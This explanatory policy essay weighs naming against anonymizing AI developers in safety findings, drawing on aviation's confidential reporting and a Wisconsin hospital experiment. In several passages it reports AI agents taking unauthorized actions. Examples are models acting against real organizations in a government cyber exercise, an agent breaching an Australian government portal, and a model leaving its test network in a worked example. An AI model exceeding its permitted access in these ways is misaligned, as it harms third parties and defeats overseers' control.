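# Naming versus anonymizing AI developers in published safety findings

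## What is at stake in naming a developer or leaving the name out?

A growing number of published safety findings concern developers, the companies that build AI models. A safety finding is a test result, an incident, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) or an assessment of a company's practice that bears on the safety of an AI system. Government institutes, regulators, academics, journalists and the developers themselves all produce such findings, and whoever publishes one has to decide whether to name the developer. Older industries have made opposite choices. Aviation authorities remove names from incident reports in the hope of receiving more of them, while health authorities publish league tables, which rank named hospitals by performance, in the hope that the worst will improve. Published scorecards now apply the hospital approach to AI by grading named organizations.

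### One test, four ways to publish it

Suppose an institute tests models from five developers, here called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm. It gives each model the same job inside a practice computer network, tells it not to leave that network, and runs the job 100 times. A model fails if it leaves in more than 5 runs. Alder's model leaves in 2 runs, Birch's in 3, Cedar's in 40, Damson's in 1 and Elm's in 4.

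| Form | What the institute publishes | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Named finding | Cedar's model left in 40 of 100 runs, with the other four developers' figures beside it | Nothing about the counts |
| Anonymized finding | Model X left in 40 of 100 runs; Models V, W, Y and Z left in 1 to 4 | Whose model failed |
| Aggregated finding, as an average | The five models left in 10% of runs | Whose model failed, and whether one model stands out |
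| Aggregated finding, as a count | One of five models failed | Whose model failed, and how badly |

Reporting only the average hides the most information. Fifty exits in 500 runs is 10%, but the figure would be the same if every model had exited ten times. All five would then have failed, and a rule for the whole industry might be the right answer. Here four passed and only Cedar's model failed. "One of five failed" shows that there is an outlier, but the sentence would be the same if Cedar's model had left in 6 runs. Replacing Cedar's name with a label like "Model X" keeps every number, and if the institute uses the same labels each year, readers can also follow whether Model X improves. But they can't use the findings to avoid Cedar, and the four developers that passed share the suspicion.

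Whichever form it picks, the institute can also give private feedback by sending each developer its own result, often with its position among unnamed peers. An anonymous label may not keep a developer's identity hidden. Re-identification, working out who is behind an anonymized or aggregated finding, is easier with five candidates than with five hundred.

Real results can be as lopsided as the invented one. *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers a cybersecurity exercise of July 2026 with seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. Reporting only the total would have spread the blame to the five models that took no such actions. A single publication can also name some models and leave others anonymous.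 The follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), names Mythos 5 in the abstract and then mentions similar results in other models "across providers" without naming them.

### Who wants the name, and why

Users want developers named so that they can choose between chatbots. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). But voters use particular chatbots, and the error rates differed between them. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*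 (2026), Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Buyers are more exposed. A bank that gives Cedar's agent a login to its own systems is exposed to whatever made the model leave its network, and it can't change supplier or add monitoring in response to a finding that names only "Model X". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists other professional readers: evaluators, who learn from incident records what behavior to test for; standards bodies, which learn what precautions work; and insurers, courts and policymakers. These readers can often do without the developer's name. An evaluator, for example, learns about as much from a finding about Model X as from one about Cedar, although a court has to know who the defendant is.

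Regulators need a developer's name to investigate or punish it, but they don't need the name to be public. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the US Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI by concealing known weaknesses. A rival such as Birch would like to know whether its own model shares the flaw, and technical detail would help with that more than the name would, but its sales staff would like to tell customers which competitor failed.

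Investors want to know about risks to the company's value. US securities law makes listed companies disclose "material" risks, those a reasonable investor would likely consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. Investors' interests only partly overlap with the public's. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had never disclosed as a risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Naming rules designed for investors would therefore miss most of the harms that cost the company nothing.

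Other states want the developer named because the harm may affect them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. States can get such information without publication. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's test findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, while the public receives an overview of trends.

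### Anonymous or confidential, and for whom?

People often use "confidential" and "anonymous" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. CIRAS, a British service for workers' health and safety concerns, accepts confidential reports but not anonymous ones. Its analysts know who made a confidential report, so they can ask that person follow-up questions, take the concern to the company without giving the person's name, and bring back the answer. They can't ask follow-up questions about an anonymous report because they don't know who made it.

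By that standard, Cedar is never anonymous to the institute. The institute anonymizes the finding by writing "Model X", but it knows in confidence that the developer is Cedar. It can therefore go back to Cedar and check the repair, but Cedar's identity can also leak, or a court can order the institute to disclose it.

It also matters who is protected. Suppose an engineer at Cedar tells a regulator about the fault. The engineer fears Cedar, which could end their career, while Cedar fears customers, plaintiffs and the press. The regulator could name Cedar but not the engineer, which is roughly what much whistleblower law aims for, or it could name neither. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation, protects the reporter "and all other parties involved", according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and NASA says it removes the identities of companies as well as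 people. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) surveyed 13 US states that collected reports of medical harm and found that they rarely disclosed the practitioner's identity but differed on disclosing the hospital's. Florida could release only a statewide summary.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report risks, and the state's annual public report on incidents will not identify the models involved, as CalMatters explains. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluation providers.

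Protecting the person who reports a fault can't always be separated from protecting the company. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that what a report discloses may reveal who made it. If only four engineers at Cedar knew of the fault, naming Cedar narrows the search to those four. The finding that pilots report more when nobody can trace them may also not apply to companies. Pilots are individuals with licenses and jobs to lose, while a company decides through managers and lawyers and may respond to quite different fears.

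### The candor claim and the pressure claim

Suppose Cedar's engineers had caught the model leaving its network months before the institute's test, and had stopped it before it reached anything. That near miss exists only in Cedar's logs. The argument for withholding names, the candor claim, runs as follows:

1. The institute promises not to publish Cedar's name.
2. Cedar's managers and lawyers expect less damage from telling.
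3. Cedar reports the near miss, in detail.
4. The institute compares it with reports from other developers, finds a common cause and warns all five.
5. Models leave their networks less often.

For a promise of anonymity to improve safety, reports would have to rise more after the promise than they do where nobody makes one. The extra reports would also have to contain things that outsiders could not have found, since trivial reports raise the count too, and somebody would have to repair something because of them. Raw counts alone can't show why reporting rose. According to the Institute of Medicine, Colorado's program for hospitals received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. It's more likely that the hospitals reported more of what was already happening than that they became that much more dangerous.

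Judging by both medical and AI reporting schemes, Step 2 looks like the weakest, because companies fear more than publication. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Leaving the company's name out of a public summary doesn't keep the report itself from being used in court. The Institute of Medicine wanted voluntary reports legally protected from use in lawsuits, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends trying out safe harbors (limited legal protection in return for early, candid reports). Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, a concern that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) links to under-reporting, and a detailed account can reveal a secret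 even if it doesn't name the company.

The pressure claim starts from the other end:

1. The institute publishes Cedar's name beside the 40 exits.
2. Buyers, investors or officials notice and understand the result.
3. Cedar expects to lose sales, money or freedom of action.
4. Cedar puts more effort into the fault than it otherwise would.
5. The model becomes safer, and not only on this test.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues similarly that a registry of AI audit results gives companies a market incentive to correct their behavior. This could be tested by checking whether named developers improve more than similar developers that got the same result privately. Without that comparison, a developer such as Cedar might have improved because it learned of the problem, rather than because the result was public.

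*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which an earlier audit had publicly named for high error rates on darker-skinned women. Within seven months of that audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not targeted, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This is decent evidence that the audit prompted the companies it named to improve, but it does not separate the effect of public naming from the effect of telling companies their results, because no company received its results only in private. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task for which they had faced public audits,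 and large gaps on other tasks.

Both claims can be true. The Institute of Medicine saw no conflict in principle between holding organizations to account and learning from their errors, but found it hard to do both in practice. Suppose developers would submit 30 reports a year in confidence but only 10 under their own names. Each named report would then have to lead to three times as much improvement as a confidential one for naming to do as much good overall. If naming doesn't reduce the number of reports, any pressure it creates is a net benefit. The number of reports lost to naming depends largely on where the evidence comes from.

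### What developers volunteer, what the law compels and what outsiders can find

A developer can always choose not to volunteer evidence. Cedar's near miss is evidence of this kind, and so is most of what happens with models that a developer uses only internally, where outside testers have no product to test. For such models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes public summaries, with the details going to regulators or trusted evaluators in non-public reports. The candor claim is strongest here. Still, developers do sometimes volunteer evidence under their own names. OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once in September 2026, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, so the prospect of publicity does not silence everyone. But Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model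 had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked, according to Fischer and Presta. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings. Nobody can count what developers kept to themselves, so the disclosures that did appear are weak evidence of how much naming suppresses.

When the law requires developers to report, silence is an offense, so in principle a legislature could publish names and lose few reports. In practice, developers still judge whether an event meets the legal definition and how fully to describe it, and fear of publicity can influence both decisions. Current definitions leave them plenty of discretion. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious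 injury, yet Fischer and Presta found that no case of an AI agent breaking out had clearly met the definition. Merken and Scarcella found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. A law can also require reports without making developers' names public. California's officials will know which developer filed a report, while the public will get anonymized and aggregated information, with the first annual report due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

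A public product can be tested without the developer disclosing anything. If the institute bought its access to Cedar's model as any customer could, it could have found the 40 exits even if Cedar had said nothing, and the candor claim gives little reason to withhold the name. Other objections remain, such as that the test was unfair. But much of the most informative testing needs help from the developer, who can refuse it next time. For example, AISI ran its July exercise with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, which it can do as a trusted testing partner, and it often tests models before their release.

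It may also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with naming. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official said this was because the companies were American and because this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

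## Does a promise of confidentiality bring out more reports?

For half a century, aviation has tested whether confidentiality makes people report more candidly, mostly through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send NASA accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did, and NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The system grew out of a crash caused by a problem that another airline already knew about.

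### Two airlines, one mountain

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, flying from Indianapolis to Washington in a storm, diverted to Dulles airport because of crosswinds. Controllers cleared the crew for the approach. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that applied only to a later stretch of the approach, and the plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport. All 92 people on board died.

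Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots discovered their mistake after landing and reported it to their company's new internal program, and United sent a warning to all its pilots. TWA's pilots never saw it, because airlines had no channel for passing on such warnings. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls that United had also told the FAA, which didn't know what to do with the information.

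This is an odd founding story for a confidential system, because the people involved did report the problem. The pilots told United, which warned its other pilots but had no way to tell TWA. A duty on airlines to share warnings might have saved Flight 514 without promising anyone secrecy. The equivalent for AI would be Cedar finding and fixing a fault in its own model, then leaving Birch to discover the same fault later.

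The FAA started its own reporting program in April 1975 and after six months had received no reports, by Connell's account. Eisenbraun's law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) attributes the lack of support partly to distrust. The FAA could punish pilots who broke its rules. Pilots and controllers also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the reports.

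NASA researched human error and had no power to punish anyone, so the FAA agreed to pay for the system and NASA agreed to run it as an "honest broker". The aviation organizations agreed to recommend it to their members only after obtaining two more changes, which kept the names of individual airlines and the make and model of the aircraft out of the database. These changes, which Eisenbraun calls minor, meant that ASRS would hide the identities of companies as well as people.

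### What happens to a report

The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* sets out what happens to a pilot's report of a mistake, such as misreading a clearance and climbing 1,000 feet too high. A later circular has replaced it, but *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) shows that the terms are nearly the same.

1. The pilot fills in a form. One part of it, the identification strip, carries the pilot's name, address and telephone number.
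2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it sends the report, with the name still on it, to the Justice Department or to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and to the FAA.
3. Two analysts with aviation experience read each of the remaining reports. If something is unclear they can telephone the pilot, and if something is urgent they can send out a warning without names.
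4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and mails it back to the pilot. It keeps no copy.
5. The analysts delete the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them. Dates and times become approximate, and airports become "ZZZ". This normally takes no more than 72 hours, unless NASA has questions for the pilot.
6. NASA adds the report to its records and puts a selection online, about 7% of what it receives.

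A report is therefore confidential for a few days, while NASA can still ask questions, and anonymous afterwards. In 1979, staff wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of them. Once NASA has mailed the strip, it has no name to leak or hand to a court. According to AOPA's article, ASRS had handled more than a million reports by 2018 and had never revealed who sent one.

The FAA adds two legal protections. The first bars its inspectors from basing a penalty on anything sent to ASRS, or on information derived from it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. This makes the promise of confidentiality enforceable, but it does not protect a pilot whom somebody else has already reported.

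The other protection, the limited immunity, covers that situation. Say the controller saw the plane climb too high and told the FAA. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot:

- did it inadvertently,
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence,
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years, and
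- can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

The strip is the proof. A pilot therefore has a reason to write to NASA even when the mistake is no secret at all.

### How many reports arrive, and what they change

The designers of ASRS expected 2,000 reports a year, but in the late 1970s it was receiving more than 5,000. Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2017) gives totals of 45,603 for 2007 and 91,970 for 2016. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Many airlines now have their own reporting programs and forward the reports to NASA, so some of the increase probably comes from better connections between databases rather than greater willingness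 to report.

The candor claim also depends on someone fixing problems because of the reports, and sometimes that clearly happens. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying toward Las Vegas on a moonless night, with permission to descend to 3,500 feet, who had to ask at least three times before a controller mentioned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. After this second such report, NASA told the FAA, and the FAA changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

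Connell's figures allow a rougher check on the whole system. Between 2007 and 2016, ASRS received about 691,000 reports and sent 2,100 alerts to the FAA and others who could act. It got 887 replies. In a third of them, the recipient had taken or begun some action because of the alert. In another 15%, the recipient had begun acting before the alert arrived, and in 21% the recipient disputed the facts. The alerts therefore led to around 290 known actions in ten years, or one for every 2,400 reports. The true number is surely higher, since some recipients may have acted without replying, and the reports are also used in research and rulemaking. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts nonessential activity by the crew during critical parts of a flight.

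Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA in 1979, told Congress that the agency's regional directors had unanimously found nothing significant in ASRS that they didn't already know. Bond was trying to cut back the system's immunity at the time, so neither his testimony nor NASA's anniversary newsletter is a neutral source.

### Denmark's 15 reports and 980 reports

The most dramatic before-and-after figures come from Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported letting two aircraft come too close together risked a fine or a suspended license. In 2000 a television journalist asked the chair of their association why Denmark had so many fewer reports than Sweden, which had about the same civilian traffic. She said controllers kept quiet because they feared punishment and disclosure. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in May 2001, and the new reporting system opened on August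 15.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, describes what happened next in *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), a guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. Controllers sent in 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives a first-year figure of more than 900, but that also came from Naviair. The Danish regulator provides better support. Its *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) lists 3,617 reports from the whole of Danish aviation in 2002. About 24% of them, or some 870, were on air traffic, which is close enough to Naviair's number to make it believable.

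The count is sound, but the 65-fold increase partly reflects a wider duty to report. Before the law, controllers had to report only "separation losses", in which two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Afterwards they had to report many other things. Naviair acknowledges this and offers a fairer comparison. Two years after the change, reports of separation losses alone had roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to 40–50. That is impressive, given that the authorities had punished controllers for these very events. Pilots' reports on flight operations rose by more than 75%.

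Even the tripling has several possible causes. The law made it an offense to fail to report or to disclose someone's report, and it gave immunity to people who reported within 72 hours. Naviair also wrote to every controller and ran an extensive briefing campaign. Danish controllers in 2002 may have reported more because they trusted the secrecy, worried less about their licenses, feared a fine for not reporting, or knew more about the system. We can't separate these causes using only the before-and-after numbers.

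The reports seem to have been useful. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation authority, describes the authority's response to private aircraft straying onto runways. The authority started a broad campaign in autumn 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Recorded cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The fall is more likely to reflect a real improvement than people tiring of reporting, because reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the life of the system, a little above the 2002 figure.

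### Is it the secrecy or the immunity?

This distinction matters to developers because an institute can promise not to publish a name, but usually can't promise that nobody will punish or sue them. The best evidence on secrecy alone is an earlier episode in Denmark. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and Denmark's accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996. Christensen mentions no change in penalties, so the loss of confidentiality is the obvious explanation. But Christensen gives neither the raw counts nor figures from a country where nothing had changed, so we can't assume that losing confidentiality would halve reporting elsewhere.

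A Dutch case shows about the same drop after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reports in FlightGlobal that Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. The similar drops don't show that secrecy and immunity matter equally, because a trial also makes the event public, so the Dutch controllers had lost some secrecy as well as some immunity.

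The American record is longer but no clearer. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. It withdrew immunity after about a year, reports became too few to be useful, and it abandoned the scheme. The drop looks like strong evidence for immunity, but pilots later ignored another FAA program even though they seem to have been offered immunity then too. Eisenbraun traces the FAA's waiver of penalties to its 1975 circular, which suggests that the offer was already in place. Pilots began to report in large numbers once NASA collected the reports. Industry witnesses told Congress that volume had risen about tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with Connell's recollection that the FAA had received nothing. On either account, immunity seems to have achieved very little when offered by an agency that pilots distrusted.

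In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity it offered for reports to ASRS, which provided something like a test of immunity's value. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond complained that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324, and that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. They compromised by limiting immunity to the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation since the program began.

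Aviation groups had warned that less immunity would mean fewer reports, yet ASRS was receiving about 38,000 a year by the early 2000s, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. Blanket immunity was evidently not essential. The total is limited evidence, though, because the new rule required two pilots who shared a mistake to file separately, so one incident could produce two reports. A better clue is that about 42% of reports to ASRS don't involve a broken rule, as Connell told AOPA, so the people who send them have little use for immunity.

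On balance, confidentiality seems nearly essential for getting people to report their own mistakes, and immunity further encourages those who may have broken a rule. Nobody has measured the size of either effect well.

### What hospitals miss

In May 2000 NASA agreed to help the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, build a copy of ASRS for medical staff. The department had an advantage because a federal statute already protected its safety data from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents.

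The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave hospitals across the country similar protection. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a "patient safety organization", a body that federal health officials have listed for the purpose. The material the hospital prepares for that body is confidential, and plaintiffs mostly cannot obtain it. The patient's medical record stays available, and the hospital must still make any reports that state law requires. The law is a closer precedent for AI than ASRS is, because it protects the institution as well as the nurse or doctor. It is hard to say how many extra reports the law brought out, because no national count existed beforehand.

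Fear of exposure may not be the main reason that hospitals miss errors. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, hospitals said that for 61% of all events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. For the remaining 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Staff reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death.

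The patients in this audit left the hospital in October 2008, before the rules under the 2005 act took effect, so the audit can't show how well the act worked. But it does show a limit on what any promise could have achieved. Even if fear explained all of the 25%, and a perfect promise of confidentiality had removed it, hospitals would have captured 39% of harmful events instead of 14% and still missed most of them. To find the rest, staff would have needed a better idea of what counts as harm, or someone else would have had to look. The same must be true of developers, because engineers such as Cedar's can report only what they notice and recognize as a near miss.

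England's experience also complicates the claim that confidentiality brings out more reports. Its National Reporting and Learning System began collecting reports from National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in 2003 and left out the names of patients and staff. From about 2009, officials also published the number of reports from each named trust, an organization that runs NHS hospitals or other services. They presented a high number as a sign of openness rather than danger. Over the next decade, the yearly total roughly doubled, to about two million. From 2010, trusts had to report deaths and severe harm, so publication can't explain the whole increase, but it clearly didn't stop trusts from reporting.

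It probably helped that the published figure rewarded reporting, so a trust that hid its errors would look worse. EUROCONTROL similarly recommends that aviation companies publish internally how much each part of the organization contributes to reporting, though it warns that managers may start setting quotas. An institute could likewise publish that Cedar had submitted twelve near misses and Elm none, without describing them. Readers would have to understand that the higher number might be to Cedar's credit.

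### Why more reports don't show how safe anyone is

When reported separation losses in Danish airspace tripled, nothing suggested that flying had become three times as dangerous, but the Danish press took more interest in how unsafe aviation looked than in the new reporting system. Naviair observed that the safest companies will at first look like the unsafe ones. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. To calculate how often incidents happen, you also need to know how many went unreported, which the reports don't show. According to FlightGlobal, Paul Wilson, then an official at Eurocontrol, guessed that controllers probably kept quiet about more than ten incidents for every one they reported.

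In the early 2000s NASA tried to measure how often safety incidents happened. It paid for telephone interviews with more than 20,000 pilots, asking how often they had experienced events such as near collisions and bird strikes. Because the interviewers chose whom to call, the results didn't depend on which pilots chose to submit reports. In 2007 NASA refused to give the results to the Associated Press, saying they could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. After an outcry, NASA's head, Michael Griffin, disowned that reason before Congress, and on December 31 the agency released an edited version of the data.

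NASA also said that it had to protect the pilots, to whom it had promised confidentiality. But industry-wide totals would not have identified any pilot or airline. The affair shows how easily a promise to individuals can end up protecting an industry, even at an agency that doesn't regulate airlines.

Secrecy can also make it harder to learn from reports. Britain's aviation authority accepts confidential reports because it considers them better than none, but it admits that they may be harder to investigate. EUROCONTROL describes a procedure in which the authority destroyed the original report, restricted access to the edited copy and did not circulate it. This may be kind to the reporter, but other airlines would learn as little from the report as TWA learned from United.

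### Protecting a pilot and protecting an airline

The NTSB names the airline when it investigates an accident, and publishes what it finds. It is public knowledge, for example, that the plane that hit the mountain in 1974 belonged to TWA. The international standard for such investigations, as EUROCONTROL quotes it, lists records that states should normally withhold: witness statements, communications between those operating the aircraft, cockpit recordings, private information about the people involved, and opinions expressed in analyzing the evidence. The airline's name is not on the list. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities went further, promising in one declaration both to promote a "just culture", which spares people punishment for honest mistakes, and to disclose the results of safety audits of their own countries within two years.

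Aviation has long protected individuals while naming organizations. ASRS is a partial exception because it removes company names too. This is partly necessary, since an airline, a route and a date may be enough to identify a crew, and was partly a concession made to get the system started. The Danish operators' complaints in 1997 show that companies also care about disclosure, though the figures don't show how much of the fall in reports came from companies and how much from their staff.

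The larger difference is who decides to report. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, and the airline can't stop it. Connell estimated that about 1.1 million Americans could do this. Cedar's near miss, however, would reach an institute only after managers and lawyers had agreed to send it. NASA makes the same distinction within aviation. It says that when a company runs its own program, worries about liability can distort an investigation, and the company may be tempted to suppress whatever would put it at a disadvantage. The closest AI equivalent of ASRS would be an independent office that Cedar's engineers could write to directly. The evidence from pilots supports such an office fairly well, but it is much weaker support for promising confidentiality to Cedar itself.

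Immunity also transfers poorly from aviation to AI. Pilots often fear an FAA penalty most, and the FAA can waive it. Cedar fears lawsuits and the loss of customers, and no safety institute can grant immunity from either. A company would therefore have to rely more on its name staying secret than a pilot does, and that secrecy would probably need legal protection like that of American hospitals.

Anyone who borrows aviation's confidentiality rules should also borrow their exclusions. Under those rules, the near miss that Cedar's engineers stopped in time would go into a database without Cedar's name. If Cedar's model had escaped and damaged someone else's systems, independent investigators would publish an account that named Cedar. California's public summaries of AI incidents, by contrast, will omit the model's name even when the model has caused serious harm.

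## Does naming hospitals improve care more than telling them privately?

The audits of face analysis products left open whether naming a company does more than telling it privately. An experiment in Wisconsin came closer to answering this by comparing hospitals named in a public report with hospitals that received their results privately and hospitals that received none.

### The Wisconsin experiment

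In the fall of 2001, the Alliance, a cooperative that employers around Madison use to buy health care, published the report QualityCounts. It rated 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin on deaths and complications in five areas, including heart care and maternity care. A hospital got a plus sign if it had fewer deaths and complications than expected, a minus sign if it had more, and a circle if it was about average. The expected figure accounted for how sick the hospital's patients were (risk adjustment). The report listed the hospitals from best to worst and marked the top group with a color band. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, employers mailed it to their staff, and community groups handed out copies.

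Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, studied how the hospitals responded. They had no say in which hospitals the Alliance named, but they randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Seven of these had unusable data, leaving 115 hospitals in all. About nine months after the Alliance published the names, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. They also tracked patients' results for two years and published them in *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005).

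| | Named publicly | Private feedback | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce hemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

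The figures on hemorrhage are the most informative. Hospitals saw bleeding after delivery as a major reason for their poor scores. Those given private feedback knew as much about their own maternity results as the named hospitals did, yet only about a quarter of those with poor scores were doing anything about the bleeding, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to make most of them act.

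Hospitals that were running more of the seven activities also tended to get better results. The nine named hospitals whose maternity ratings improved had been running an average of 5.7 activities, while the ten whose ratings stayed the same had been running an average of 2.6.

However, the named hospitals did more only in the areas that the report had rated, much like the companies in the face analysis audits. When the researchers asked where hospitals had put most of their effort over the past year, all three groups gave the same answers, mainly pain control, the use of restraints and preventing falls. If the institute published how often each model leaves a practice network, Cedar would probably work on that, and might do nothing about unpublished faults.

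### Why the result is weaker than it looks

The biggest weakness is that the Alliance did not choose the named hospitals at random. It named those in the region where its members bought care, and only the other hospitals were randomly assigned to get private feedback or no report. The Alliance had already been pressing its local hospitals to improve, so they may have been readier to respond than hospitals elsewhere. Hibbard and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the three groups at the start. But only 5% of the named hospitals started with better-than-expected maternity scores, against 21% of those with private feedback and 26% of those with no report, so the named group had more room to improve. This matters less for the comparison in the last row of the table, where every hospital began with a poor score.

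Besides publicity, the named hospitals received more information about how other hospitals were doing than the private reports contained, and part of the difference may have come from that comparison. An institute could provide the same comparison without publishing any names. The Alliance also later set up a fund to help hospitals improve, and two of the first projects it paid for concerned maternity care. Other events would have reduced the difference between the groups, such as a statewide coalition's campaign against hemorrhage, which was aimed at every Wisconsin hospital with a maternity ward.

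The nine-month results also rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital whose poor score had just appeared in the newspaper had more reason to say it was working to improve. The two-year results come from patient records, but only eight named hospitals started with poor maternity scores. If one more had failed to improve, the share still doing poorly would have risen from 13% to 25%.

One hospital did change the result of another analysis, which covered all the hospitals, good and bad, and took account of their size and how precisely their scores had been measured. Named hospitals and those given private feedback improved by almost the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. Hibbard and colleagues traced the similarity to one large regional hospital, the only named one whose rating had fallen. When they left it out, the average improvement was 0.69 on their scale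 for named hospitals, 0.37 for private feedback and 0.10 for no report, and all the differences were statistically significant.

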